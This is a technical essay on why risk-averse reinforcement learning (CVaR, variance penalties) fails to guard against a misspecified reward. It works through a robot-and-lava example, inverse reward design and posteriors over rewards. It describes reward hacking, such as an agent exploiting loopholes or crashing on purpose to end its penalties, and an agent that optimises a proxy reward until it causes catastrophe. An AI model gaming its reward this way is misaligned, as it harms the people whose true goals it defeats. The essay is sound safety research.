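# Why risk aversion over stochastic outcomes does not protect against a misspecified reward

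## Rewards, returns and the two kinds of uncertainty

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a trading program, learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. A designer writes the reward function, or trains one from examples, hoping that the behaviour that earns the most reward is also the behaviour she wants. The result can still be bad, either because a sensible plan turns out badly by chance or because the reward function is wrong. Researchers have worked for decades on making agents cautious about chance, but this caution does not protect against a mistaken reward function.

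Suppose an engineer builds a robot to drive to a target. Its reward function gives it 20 points for arriving and deducts 1 point per step, plus a little more for driving over grass. She tests it on lawns and dirt tracks, where it behaves well. It then goes to work in a place with a field of lava, which she never considered when writing the reward function, and the shortest route to the target runs straight across. The robot can make the crossing, but the heat ruins its casing, and the reward function deducts nothing for that damage. (If the lava stopped the robot, it would miss out on the 20 points, so its reward would reflect the harm.) A colleague suggests making the robot risk-averse, so that it prefers routes whose worst results are tolerable. There is a short argument that it still won't avoid the lava, because it measures danger with the same reward function that leaves lava out. To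 judge that argument, we need to distinguish several quantities that are often all called "risk".

### The robot's decision problem

The usual model is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states (for the robot, its square and the terrain there), a set of actions (moving one square north, south, east or west), and a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The model also has a reward function and, in the simplest version, a horizon, which is the number of steps after which the episode ends. The robot's horizon is 20 steps.

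A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Running a policy once produces a trajectory, which is the sequence of states and actions that occurred. The return of that trajectory, G, is the sum of the rewards along it. Because wheels can slip, the same policy can produce different trajectories. G is therefore a random variable, and ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest mean return, E[G]. Many papers also shrink later rewards by a discount factor, but this does not affect the argument here.

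None of this explains where the reward function comes from. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) makes this point and introduced the robot and the lava in a slightly different form. It separates the true reward, which captures what the designer wants, from the proxy reward, which is the function she gave the agent. If asked, our engineer would deduct 100 points for driving across lava. That penalty is part of the true reward, which the robot never sees. An agent that treats the proxy reward as the true reward is called a literal agent.

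A loophole is behaviour that scores well on the proxy reward and badly on the true reward. The lava crossing is a loophole because it takes 8 steps and so returns 12 on the proxy reward but −88 on the true reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite other examples, such as a vacuum cleaner that ejects collected dust so that it can collect more, and a racing boat in a computer game that loops in place to gather points instead of finishing the race. They call these cases reward hacking and class the lava as a negative side effect, but both kinds of behaviour fit the definition of a loophole.

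A square of lava is also an unanticipated state, meaning a kind of state the designer did not have in mind when she wrote the proxy reward. Some loopholes involve states the designer did anticipate. The designer of the vacuum cleaner had certainly thought about dust, but she rewarded the wrong thing about it. An unanticipated state also need not be a loophole, since it may turn out to be harmless or even welcome.

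### Chance and ignorance

Suppose the robot has another route, a shortcut along a crumbling dirt bank, where one run in twenty ends in the ditch. After ten thousand runs the robot has a very precise estimate of that rate, but the shortcut is no safer. This is outcome risk, the spread in the return that comes from chance in the environment or the policy while the reward function stays fixed. The robot can avoid this risk by taking a different route, but it can't reduce the risk by learning more about the bank.

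By contrast, if the lava crossing always takes exactly 8 steps, its return under the proxy reward is 12 on every run, with no spread. But the robot doesn't know whether the engineer would score that drive at 12 or at −88. This is reward uncertainty, a lack of knowledge about which reward function is the true one. The engineer could resolve it by telling the robot which score is right, and a demonstration in which she steers around the field might also resolve it.

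Statisticians call uncertainty that comes from chance aleatoric and uncertainty that comes from ignorance epistemic. Gathering more data about an unknown phenomenon reduces only epistemic uncertainty (Rigter, 2022, *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*), and this is the usual test for telling the two apart. *Risk-Sensitive Deep RL* (Zhong, Fang and colleagues, 2020) adds that even unlimited data would not remove aleatoric uncertainty, and describes the standard risk measures as essentially measures of it.

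The term "epistemic uncertainty" can mislead here, because papers on reinforcement learning usually use it to mean that the agent does not yet know how its environment works. *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 72 papers on safe reinforcement learning, gives the example of an agent that falls into a hole. If the world is deterministic, chance plays no part in the fall, and an agent with enough experience can avoid the hole. The survey calls this an exploration risk, the one type in its scheme that knowledge can eliminate. But experience helps there only because the fall has a low utility by the measure the agent already uses. Rigter also allows for uncertainty about the reward function as well as the transitions, and has the agent reduce it by interacting with the environment. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh,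 Mannor and colleagues, 2015) devotes a chapter to the risk that comes from uncertain model parameters. Someone can work on all of this without doubting that the reward signal is the right one. The lava case requires uncertainty about what the designer intended, which is reduced by data about the designer.

Each kind of uncertainty has its own kind of caution. An agent averse to outcome risk prefers policies whose return, under one fixed reward function, has a better lower tail or less spread. An agent averse to reward uncertainty prefers policies that do acceptably under all the reward functions it finds plausible, so it needs some record of which ones those are. This record is often a posterior over rewards, which is the set of probabilities the agent gives to candidate reward functions after seeing the evidence.

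### Two measures of outcome risk

*Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, 2023) illustrates risk aversion with two lotteries. One pays 1000 with probability 0.05 and otherwise nothing, and the other pays 50 for certain. Both have a mean of 50, so an agent that maximises the mean is indifferent between them, while most people take the sure 50. Many formulas can express that preference, and two matter most for what follows.

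Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average return over the worst share α of runs. Let q(u) be the u-quantile of the return, the lowest value z for which the probability of a return at or below z is at least u. Then

CVaR_α(G) = (1/α) × ∫ q(u) du, with u running from 0 to α.

*On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) defines conditional value at risk (CVaR) so that it equals the mean return at α = 1 and approaches the worst possible return as α shrinks towards 0. The quantile q(α) alone is the value at risk, an older measure that does not measure how far returns fall below that quantile.

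The variance penalty is simpler. It scores a policy by

E[G] − λ × Var(G), with λ > 0,

where a larger λ means more aversion to spread. Panda, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic*, use the same objective and write β for λ.

The robot gets along the dirt bank in 10 steps on 80% of runs, for a return of 20 − 10 = 10. On 15% it slips, needs 16 steps, and gets a return of 4. On the remaining 5% it lands in the ditch and stays there until the episode ends, for a return of −20. A detour on firm dirt always takes 14 steps and gives a return of 6. Neither route has lava, and the proxy and true rewards are the same on both.

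The mean return for the bank is 0.80 × 10 + 0.15 × 4 + 0.05 × (−20) = 7.6. CVaR at α = 10% averages the worst tenth of runs, which consists of the 5% that end in the ditch and another 5% from the slips, so it is (0.05 × (−20) + 0.05 × 4) / 0.10 = −8. The mean squared return is 102.4, so the variance is 102.4 − 7.6² = 44.64.

| Score | Dirt bank | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| Mean return | 7.6 | 6 |
| CVaR, worst 5% | −20 | 6 |
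| CVaR, worst 10% | −8 | 6 |
| CVaR, worst 20% | −2 | 6 |
| CVaR, worst 60% | 6 | 6 |
| Mean − 0.01 × variance | 7.15 | 6 |
| Mean − 0.1 × variance | 3.14 | 6 |

A risk-neutral robot takes the bank. A robot that maximises CVaR takes the detour at any α below 60%, and one with a variance penalty takes it once λ exceeds about 0.036.

Godbout and Durand also give an equivalent definition, in which CVaR is the lowest mean that can be reached by reweighting the probabilities of the outcomes, provided no probability grows by a factor of more than 1/α. At α = 10%, the probability of the ditch can rise from 5% to 50%, the other 50% goes to the slips, and the mean is again −8. The reweighting changes only the probabilities of the outcomes, not their returns, and it cannot make an outcome possible if its probability was zero.

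Variance, unlike CVaR, counts good surprises as well as bad ones. Rigter warns that this can make a variance penalty irrational, because an improvement in every possible outcome may still lower the score. Suppose the detour had a one-in-five chance of earning an extra 20 points and otherwise earned the same as before. The mean would rise to 10 and the variance to 64, so with λ = 0.1 the score would fall from 6 to 3.6. CVaR at 10% would stay at 6.

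The CVaR used above is "static", meaning that it is applied once, to the return of the whole episode. "Dynamic" CVaR is applied again at every step, which compounds the pessimism. Rigter's example has two steps, each with two equally likely transitions, and a penalty at the end. The worst half of the runs have penalties of 2 and 4, so static CVaR at 50% is their average, 3. Dynamic CVaR counts only the worse transition at each step, which gives 4.

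### A warning about α

Papers disagree about what α stands for. Here it is the share of worst outcomes being averaged, so a smaller α means more caution. Godbout and Durand follow this convention, as does *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026). Others treat α as a confidence level, so that α = 0.95 refers to the worst 5%. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015) mixes the two. It defines CVaR on costs with a factor of 1/(1 − α), which makes α a confidence level, but describes the result in words as the average of the worst α-fraction of losses. For the dirt bank at α = 0.95, the formula gives the ditch's return of −20, while the verbal description would average the worst 95% of runs and give about 7.5.

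The sign convention also varies. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz report CVaR as a loss, so the −8 in the table would be 8 in their notation.

### From portfolios to robots

Outcome risk aversion came to reinforcement learning from finance. In *Portfolio Selection* (1952), Markowitz rejected the rule that an investor should simply maximise expected return. He considered instead a rule that treats expected return as desirable and variance of return as undesirable, which is the idea behind the variance penalty. Howard and Matheson extended risk aversion to sequential decisions twenty years later in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, which gave the field its name, according to Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz. Their criterion was exponential, −(1/γ) × ln E[exp(−γG)], where γ sets the degree of risk aversion. For small γ, it is approximately the mean of G minus γ/2 times its variance, which is similar to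 the penalty above.

Variance is hard to optimise. Sobel (1982), in *The variance of discounted Markov decision processes*, derived formulas for the variance of the return but also discussed the obstacles to using them in an algorithm. In 1989 Filar and colleagues, in *Variance-Penalized Markov Decision Processes*, recast the variance-penalised problem as a nonlinear program. Zhong and colleagues cite a later proof that finding an exactly optimal policy under a limit on variance is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist, even for an agent that knows its environment perfectly.

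CVaR also came from finance. *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2000) showed how to minimise it for a portfolio of financial instruments, and it has since become a standard measure in banking regulation. It complicates sequential problems because the best policy for static CVaR may have to depend on earlier events in the episode as well as on the current state.

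These methods work well when the reward function is right. Rigter describes a choice between medical treatments, where an aggressive plan may have the best outcome for most patients but serious consequences for a minority. A doctor may reasonably prefer a gentler plan with a slightly worse average, and a low α expresses that preference. Godbout and Durand mention planning the shortest path to an organ in surgery, where some paths run too close to an artery. Chow and colleagues tested their algorithms on choosing online advertisements and kept worst-case revenue above the company's yearly target. Panda and colleagues applied a variance penalty to the manufacture of high-temperature superconductors. It reduced the standard deviation of the return by 63% and the steady-state variability of the critical current (the most the material can carry while superconducting) by 74%. A manufacturer who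 has to meet a specification on every batch will often give up some average performance for that consistency.

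## Why a risk measure on returns cannot detect an error in the reward

In all of these applications, somebody has already correctly decided what counts as a loss. Most research makes the same assumption. Javed, Brown and colleagues observed in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) that work on safe and robust reinforcement learning mainly guards against noise in the transitions and optimises for a single reward function. If that reward function is wrong, a risk-averse agent cannot detect the error from its risk measure.

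### The argument

The robot at the edge of the lava field has several policies to choose from. For each one, it estimates the distribution of returns across runs and applies its risk measure to that distribution. It then picks the policy with the best score.

1. The risk measure's only input is the distribution of the proxy return under each policy.
2. The true reward does not enter that distribution, which depends only on the policy, the transition rule and the proxy reward. So for a given proxy reward, the agent chooses the same policy whatever the true reward is.
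3. Aversion to outcome risk therefore guarantees nothing, on its own, about the true return.

The first premise, that the risk measure depends only on the distribution of the return, holds for CVaR, which averages quantiles of the return, and for the variance penalty, which uses only the mean and variance. It also holds for Howard and Matheson's exponential criterion. Dynamic CVaR is a slight exception because it also depends on how the return builds up step by step. But it uses only transition probabilities and proxy rewards, so the rest of the argument still applies.

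As an example of the second premise, suppose two engineers write the same reward function. One is about to scrap her robot and does not care about its casing, so for her the proxy reward is the true reward. The other's true reward would deduct 100 points for crossing lava. Both robots receive the same inputs and make the same choices. If they cross the lava, the first engineer gets a return of 12 and the second gets −88. Changing α might make both robots take the detour, but no value of α makes only the second robot take it.

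A designer writes the proxy reward with the true reward in mind, so the proxy carries information about what she wants. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) measures this information in bits, as the mutual information between the true and the proxy reward. In the paper's model, the agent learns about the designer's preferences only through the proxy. For a given proxy, replacing the mean with CVaR changes how the agent uses that information but doesn't add to it.

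The possible loss also has no limit. If the engineer would deduct P points for the lava instead of 100, crossing it has a true return of 12 − P. The robot's choice does not depend on P, so it would still cross the lava however large P is.

Still, "guarantees nothing" is a modest conclusion. If the lava field were wider and the crossing took 16 steps, its proxy return would be 4, and the robot would take the detour and its return of 6. The engineer would be happy with that, although the robot would have avoided the lava only because it was slow. To conclude that the agent will exploit a loophole, we need one more premise:

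4. The loophole's proxy return gets a better score on the risk measure than the proxy return of any acceptable policy.

Whether this is true depends on the environment and on how good the agent is at finding loopholes. Marklund and colleagues give conditions under which a very capable agent that maximises a fixed proxy reward causes a catastrophe, unless the designer has supplied an impractically large amount of information. They define a catastrophe as a true value below a threshold, which lies between what an agent achieves by acting in complete ignorance and the worse result of skilfully optimising an arbitrary reward function. Under these conditions, simple or random behaviour is safe. In one of their examples, an agent maintains the software of an energy grid. If it acted at random, it would struggle to get a single change accepted, so it would need to be competent to do serious harm.

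The same paper says that most recorded cases of reward hacking are benign and that designers can usually fix them by changing the objective. So the fourth premise is more plausible for more capable agents, but it needs support in each case. In two kinds of case, a risk-averse agent provably still exploits the loophole.

### When nothing is left to chance

Suppose that each action in each state leads to exactly one next state, so the wheels never slip. A policy that does not randomise then follows a single path and has the same proxy return, g, on every run. Every quantile of the return equals g, and so

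CVaR_α(G) = (1/α) × ∫ g du = g, with u running from 0 to α.

The variance is zero, so the variance-penalised score, g − λ × 0, is also g, as is the mean. A CVaR agent, a variance-penalising agent and a risk-neutral agent therefore rank the paths in the same order for any α and λ, and all take the path with the highest proxy return. With a crossing worth 12 and a detour worth 6, all three robots drive over the lava. Lowering α to 1% makes no difference, because the worst 1% of runs are the same as the other 99%.

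Randomising, for instance by tossing a coin between the lava and the detour, doesn't help a cautious agent do better. Each run still follows one of the available paths, so no run can return more than g*, the highest proxy return of any path. The average of the worst runs therefore can't exceed g*, and it equals g* only if every run returns g*, since the lowest quantiles can't reach the maximum unless all the others do. The variance-penalised score can't exceed g* either, because the mean is at most g* and the penalty can only reduce it. The coin toss between 12 and 6 has a mean of 9 and a variance of 9. Its CVaR at 10% is 6, and its score with λ = 0.1 is 8.1, both below 12.

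This result extends Marklund and colleagues' theorem, which is about a risk-neutral agent. In any deterministic environment that meets the theorem's conditions, a CVaR agent with the same proxy reward would take a path with the same proxy return as the risk-neutral agent's path. Unless several paths tie for the highest proxy return, both agents would take the same path and end in the same catastrophe.

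Randomising does not help a CVaR agent in environments with chance either, provided it knows the probabilities. The proof uses another way of writing CVaR, which appears in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*:

CVaR_α(G) = max over b of { b − (1/α) × E[max(b − G, 0)] }.

Here b is a threshold, and the expectation is the average amount by which the return falls short of it. For any fixed b, tossing a coin between two policies averages their shortfalls. The two policies may have different best thresholds, but the coin toss uses a single threshold for both. Its CVaR is therefore at most the average of the two policies' CVaRs, which can't exceed the larger of them. Similar reasoning applies to the variance penalty. The coin toss's mean is the average of the two means, but its variance is the average of the two variances plus an extra amount when the means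 differ.

Some other risk measures do favour randomising. Delage, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2019) identify several in *"Dice"-sion making under uncertainty*, including some that penalise deviations from the mean. *Risk-Averse Markov Decision Processes through a Distributional Lens* (2022) gives an example with costs, where lower scores are better. One option costs 5 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, while the other costs 1.4 with probability 0.5 and otherwise nothing. The risk measure is the larger of two quantities: the CVaR of the worst 50%, and a blend of 80% mean cost with 20% CVaR of the worst 10%. Each option scores 1.4, but a coin toss between them scores 1.2, because each option's higher score comes from a different quantity. Randomising helps here only because both costs are random. If they were certain, the toss would only mix the lower cost with the higher one.

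Randomising can also help when the decision maker does not know the probabilities. *The value of randomized strategies in distributionally robust risk averse network interdiction* (2020) tested this on choosing which links of a network to block. Randomised plans had a lower CVaR of cost than fixed plans in every out-of-sample test, although fixed plans are optimal when the distribution is known. For our robot, though, a coin toss only changes how often it takes each route, and it would still score the lava at 12.

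### When the loophole has the better odds

Real wheels slip, so suppose the lava is slippery too and the crossing takes 8 steps on 80% of runs, 11 steps on 15% and 13 steps on 5%. The proxy returns are then 12, 9 and 7. The dirt bank from the earlier example returns 10, 4 and −20 with the same probabilities, so the lava crossing has the higher return in all three cases.

The general form of this relation is first-order stochastic dominance. One return dominates another if, for every threshold z, it is no more likely than the other to fall at or below z. *Simplification of Risk Averse POMDPs with Performance Guarantees* (2024) gives an equivalent definition, in which every increasing function has at least as high an expected value on the first return as on the second. Anyone who prefers more to less would therefore accept the dominating return, regardless of how much they dislike risk.

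If the loophole's proxy return dominates that of a safe policy, each of its quantiles is at least as high:

q_loophole(u) ≥ q_safe(u) for every u.

CVaR is the average of q(u) over u from 0 to α. Averaging both sides over that range preserves the inequality, so the loophole's CVaR is at least as high at every α. It is strictly higher if the inequality is strict among the worst outcomes, as it is for the robot:

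| Score on the proxy reward | Lava crossing | Dirt bank | Detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR, worst 5% | 7 | −20 | 6 |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 8 | −8 | 6 |
| CVaR, worst 20% | 8.5 | −2 | 6 |
| Mean return | 11.3 | 7.6 | 6 |

The lava crossing ranks first in every row. Its lead over the bank grows from 3.7 points on the mean to 27 points on the worst 5% of runs, so a more cautious robot has a stronger reason to choose the lava over the bank. The true returns of the crossing are −88, −91 and −93, but the table would be the same if they were −1,000.

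The variance penalty does not always respect dominance, as the earlier example of the detour with a possible bonus showed. A simple case is a choice between a certain return of 0 and an even chance of 0 or 10. With λ = 0.3, the gamble scores 5 − 0.3 × 25 = −2.5 and the certain return scores 0, so the agent rejects the gamble even though the gamble never returns less than 0. The agent makes the same choice for any λ above 0.2.

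Economists have argued about this defect since 1969, when the insurance theorist Karl Borch used it against Markowitz's approach to investment. Johnstone and Lindley (2013), in *Mean-Variance and Expected Utility*, illustrate Borch's point with two lottery tickets. With equal probability, ticket A pays 25 or −5, and ticket B pays 45 or −5. A has a mean of 10 and a variance of 225, while B has a mean of 20 and a variance of 625. B is obviously better, yet the variance-penalised score favours A for any λ above 0.025. Borch concluded that no rational investor could have preferences over means and variances alone. Johnstone and Lindley think this goes too far, but they agree that nobody could reasonably be indifferent between the two tickets.

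So a variance penalty can keep an agent away from a loophole that dominates every alternative. The slippery lava crossing has a variance of 2.11, and a robot with λ above about 2.5 prefers the detour. It does so because of a few lost steps, and it would go back to the lava as soon as somebody fitted better tyres. (A loophole that pays off only as a gamble can put off a CVaR agent as well.)

### Changing the odds but not the scores

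CVaR can look as though it allows for mistakes, because there is a way of writing it as a game against an imagined adversary. This is the reweighting definition from the previous section, here in full:

CVaR_α(G) = min over ξ of Σ P(τ) × ξ(τ) × G(τ),

subject to 0 ≤ ξ(τ) ≤ 1/α and Σ P(τ) × ξ(τ) = 1.

The sums run over trajectories τ, where P(τ) is the probability of τ under the policy and ξ(τ) is the weight the adversary gives τ. Godbout and Durand describe 1/α as the adversary's budget.

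The returns G(τ) are fixed throughout, and they are proxy returns. If the lava crossing always takes 8 steps, it has a single trajectory with probability 1. The only permitted weight is 1, and the value is 12 however small α is. On slippery lava the adversary can at most put all the weight on the 13-step crossing, which returns 7. To reproduce the engineer's objection, it would have to change the return of an 8-step crossing from 12 to −88, and no choice of weights can do that. (Policy regularisation, a different technique, does correspond to an adversary that changes the reward itself, as Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues showed in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (2022).)

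The adversary can make the agent's model of the world wrong. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015) proved an exact version of this in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, a different paper from the one on advertising. Their adversary can multiply the probability of each transition by some factor, as long as the probabilities still add up to 1 at every step and the product of the factors along any trajectory does not exceed a budget η. If η = 10 and the adversary makes the first slip five times as likely, the remaining factors in that run can multiply to at most 2. The expected cost under the worst such changes equals the CVaR of the cost at α = 1/η. The proof multiplies the factors along each trajectory into a single weight that is never negative, never exceeds η and averages to 1, which are the conditions in the dual form.

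The result connects risk-averse planning to robust planning, in which an agent maximises its expected return in the worst of a set of plausible models. Rigter points out that this makes the agent averse to ignorance about the model but neutral towards chance. An agent that maximises CVaR gets some of the same protection from a single model. It is also less pessimistic than the usual robust planner, because the shared budget prevents the worst from happening at every step.

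Chow and colleagues tested the idea on a grid of 64 by 53 squares with 80 obstacles. Each step had a cost of 1, hitting an obstacle had a cost of 40 and ended the run, and one move in twenty went in a random direction. Using the original map, they computed a risk-neutral policy and one that minimised CVaR, the average cost over the worst 11% of outcomes. They then shifted each obstacle by one square with probability 0.5 and ran each policy 400 times on the altered maps. The risk-neutral policy failed more than 120 times and the CVaR policy failed 5 times, while the average cost of a successful run was only about 4% higher under the CVaR policy.

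That is a large benefit for a small sacrifice, although the theorem does not strictly cover it. Moving an obstacle makes a collision possible in a square where it was impossible on the original map, and reweighting the original probabilities cannot make an impossible event possible. More likely, random moves had already made it risky to drive close to an obstacle, so the cautious policy kept far enough away to tolerate a shift of one square. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) later showed that Chow and colleagues' planning algorithm does not always find the best policy, however finely it divides up the risk levels. This flaw in the planner doesn't undermine the link between CVaR and wrong transition probabilities, and the failure counts are still valid measurements of the policies that the planner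 produced.

All of this protection relied on the penalty of 40 for a collision. If the designers had forgotten it, hitting an obstacle would carry no penalty, and it would also stop the penalty of 1 per step by ending the mission. The plan with the lowest total penalty would be to crash into the nearest obstacle, as long as it was closer than the destination. A more risk-averse agent would look for the obstacle it could hit most reliably.

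The weights can even enlarge an error in the reward. Suppose the ditch beside the dirt bank does 30 points of damage that the proxy reward leaves out, so the worst 5% of runs should return −50 instead of −20. The mean return is then too high by 0.05 × 30 = 1.5 points. The CVaR of the worst 10% gives the ditch a weight of one half, so it is too high by 0.5 × 30 = 15 points.

*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* analyses this amplification for an agent that learns its reward function from human comparisons, up to C of which an attacker has reversed. The paper proves an upper limit on the agent's total loss compared with the best policy. The part of the limit due to reversed comparisons grows in proportion to C/α, while the part due to sampling error grows only with the square root of 1/α. Actual losses may grow more slowly than the limit. The paper's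 remedy is to give less weight to comparisons about which the current reward estimate is uncertain. The agent does this while estimating the reward, before it plans with CVaR.

### Where doubt about the reward would appear

A standard identity in statistics, the law of total variance, shows what is missing from the agent's calculation. Suppose the agent does not know the reward function, and let R stand for the unknown function, with a posterior over its possible values. Then

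Var(G) = E[Var(G | R)] + Var(E[G | R]).

The term E[Var(G | R)] is outcome risk, the variance in return due to chance under each candidate reward function, averaged over the candidates. The term Var(E[G | R]) is reward uncertainty, the variance in the policy's mean return across the candidates.

If an agent has one fixed reward function, R has only one possible value, so E[G | R] is a single number with zero variance. The reward-uncertainty term is therefore zero for every policy, and λ multiplies only outcome risk.

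Suppose the robot gives a 10% probability to a reward function that deducts 100 points for lava. A lava crossing that always takes 8 steps then has an outcome-risk term of 0 and a reward-uncertainty term of 0.9 × 0.1 × 100² = 900. Both candidate reward functions agree on the dirt bank, so its reward-uncertainty term is 0, and its outcome-risk term is still 44.64. If we now fix the reward function at the proxy, the bank's variance stays at 44.64 but the lava crossing's falls from 900 to 0, so the literal robot treats the more dangerous route as perfectly safe.

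CVaR does not split into a sum like this, but it can be applied in two layers. *SENTINEL* (Eriksson, Basu and colleagues, 2021) does this with composite risk, which applies one risk measure to the effects of chance within each plausible model of the environment and a second to the results across models. Earlier work had used a weighted sum of the two variances. If there is only one model, the outer measure receives a single number and returns it unchanged. Javed and colleagues compute a policy's expected return under each candidate reward function and apply CVaR to those values. Ordinary risk-averse reinforcement learning uses the same formula but applies it to the distribution of returns under a single reward function.

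### Would a cautious agent notice the lava?

A capable robot can have an excellent model of the field and recognize that lava is dangerous. It may predict the temperature of the rock, when its casing will begin to warp, and perhaps that the engineer will be furious. But these predictions affect its choice only if they change the proxy return, and here they don't. A risk measure determines how the robot weighs good returns against bad ones, and every return from the lava counts as good.

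*Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a self-driving car may learn to drive recklessly if its reward function depends on speed but not safety. Making the car averse to outcome risk would protect only against dangers that lower this reward. The car would avoid manoeuvres that occasionally end in a serious crash, because a crash brings it to a halt. It would have no reason to avoid frightening cyclists or passing a few centimetres from a pedestrian, because neither slows it down.

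Unfamiliarity with the lava may keep a risk-averse robot away for a while. If the robot does not know how its wheels will grip hot rock, its predicted returns for the crossing are widely spread, and it may avoid the lava if it takes this uncertainty into account. But a few successful crossings, a good simulator, or data from another robot would remove this doubt about grip, and the lava would then look like the safest route.

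A person in the robot's position would probably stop at the edge for another reason. She would remember that the engineer tested the robot on lawns and dirt tracks, and would suspect that the missing penalty for lava was an oversight. This requires treating the reward function as possibly incomplete evidence of what the engineer wants. A literal agent cannot do this, and lowering α or raising λ will not change that.

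## How uncertainty about the reward makes an agent avoid unfamiliar states

A reward function is evidence of what its author wants, even where it is wrong, as long as we know which situations she had in mind. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built a method called inverse reward design on this idea. The robot treats the engineer's proxy reward as evidence about its task rather than as the definition of it. It infers which true rewards could have led a reasonably competent engineer to write that proxy for lawns and dirt tracks, and it considers all of them when it plans.

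People often work out what a speaker means by considering what the speaker could have said instead. Someone who hears that some of the apples are red usually concludes that some are not, because a speaker who meant all of them would have said "all". Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the proxy reward as a remark of this kind, which the robot has to interpret in context.

### From the proxy reward to a posterior

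The method describes a trajectory τ by a list of features, f(τ), such as the number of steps, the number of grass squares, the number of lava squares and whether the robot arrived. A reward function is a list of weights w, one per feature, and the return is the weighted sum of the features, w·f(τ). The engineer's proxy has weights of 20 for arriving, −1 for each step, a further −1 for each grass square and 0 for each lava square.

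Let w stand for the true weights and v for the proxy weights that the engineer wrote. M is the training environment, meaning the map and transition rule she had in mind. F(v) is the list of average feature counts that the robot would produce in M if it pursued v. The model of the engineer is

P(v | w, M) ∝ exp(β × w·F(v)).

The product w·F(v) is the true return that the designer would get in the training environment by writing the proxy v. The higher this return, the more likely she is to write v. The number β measures how reliably she picks a proxy with a high return. At β = 0 she picks at random, and at a very high β she almost always picks a proxy with the highest return.

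Bayes' rule turns this around to give the posterior over rewards:

P(w | v, M) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × w·F(v)) / Z(w).

P(w) is the prior, the probability the robot gave to w before it saw the proxy. Z(w) is the sum of exp(β × w·F(v′)) over every proxy v′ that the engineer could have written. Without this divisor, the robot would favour reward functions that give points for everything, since any proxy scores well under them.

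Suppose the training yard has two routes to the target, one of 10 steps on dirt and one of 8 steps, 4 of them on grass. The proxy deducts 1 per grass square, which makes the dirt route worth 10 and the grass route worth 8, so the robot stays off the grass. Suppose the true deduction is either 1 or 0.25, with equal prior probability, and the engineer could only have written one of these two values. If the true deduction is 0.25, the grass route is really worth 11, and the engineer made a mistake by writing 1. With β = 1, the probability that she would write 1 is e¹⁰/(e¹⁰ + e⁸) = 0.88 if the true deduction is 1, and e¹⁰/(e¹⁰ + e¹¹) = 0.27 if it is 0.25. The posterior probability that the true deduction is 1 is 0.88/(0.88 + 0.27), or about 77%. With a more reliable engineer, at β = 3, it is 95%.

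In a realistic problem, Z(w) takes a lot of computation, because the robot has to solve a planning problem for every proxy the engineer might have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two approximations. One replaces the full sum with a sum over a random sample of proxies. In the other, the robot works out how it would behave in the training environment under v, treats this behaviour as if the engineer had demonstrated it β times, and infers her reward function from the demonstrations. Methods for that last step already existed, and *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) had introduced the first that produces a posterior over rewards. Replacing the proxy with demonstrations is reasonable because, in this model, the proxy only carries information about which behaviour is good in the training environment.

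### Why the lava stays uncertain

Now suppose the robot also considers two possible weights for lava, 0 with a prior probability of 95% and −100 with 5%. The training yard contains no lava, so the lava count in F(v) is zero whichever proxy the engineer writes. The lava weight is multiplied by zero in the exponent and in every term of Z(w), and it drops out of both. Whatever the other weights are, the posterior therefore gives

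P(lava weight | other weights, v, M) = P(lava weight | other weights).

If the prior treats the lava weight as independent of the others, its probability stays at 5% for any β, while the same calculation raises the probability of the grass deduction from 50% to 77% or 95%, depending on β. The robot therefore becomes more confident only about what the engineer tested.

The engineer's weight of 0 for lava is not evidence that lava is harmless. A weight of −100 would have produced the same behaviour in the yard, so under the model she is equally likely to write either weight, whatever she thinks of lava.

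This reasoning depends on the robot having the right M. Suppose someone wrongly tells the robot that the engineer had the lava field in mind, where crossing is worth 12 and the detour is worth 6. If she had wanted to deduct 100 points for lava, writing 0 would have given her a true return of −88 instead of 6, a mistake a competent designer would almost never make. The robot would therefore become practically certain that lava is harmless.

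The same reasoning applies to features that always occur together in training. Suppose the robot has two sensors for the target, and they always agree in the yard. Their counts are then equal, so returns depend only on the sum of their weights. The robot can learn about this sum from the proxy, but not how to divide it between the sensors. If one sensor later reads a square as target and the other reads it as grass, the robot can't tell whether the square is worth anything. This is a simple model of the racing boat, whose designers had probably thought only about races in which scoring points and finishing went together. In the gridworlds of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, robots that planned cautiously with the posterior mostly avoided both kinds of trap.

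### Averaging cancels the uncertainty

The robot still needs a rule for choosing a route. The obvious one is to maximise the expected return over the posterior, but

Σ P(w | v, M) × w·f(τ) = w̄·f(τ), summing over w,

where w̄ is the list of posterior mean weights. The robot therefore makes the same choices as a literal agent whose reward function is w̄. The appendix to the inverse reward design paper points this out and warns that a robot planning in this way ignores the uncertainty it has gone to such trouble to compute. The result doesn't depend on the linear form, since a return is a sum of rewards and the mean of a sum is the sum of the means.

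A robot that plans with the mean weight makes the same plan whether the lava weight is certain to be −1 or equally likely to be 99 or −101. If the prior for the lava weight is symmetric around zero, the mean is 0, which is also the weight in the proxy. The robot then drives across the lava, as it would have without any inference.

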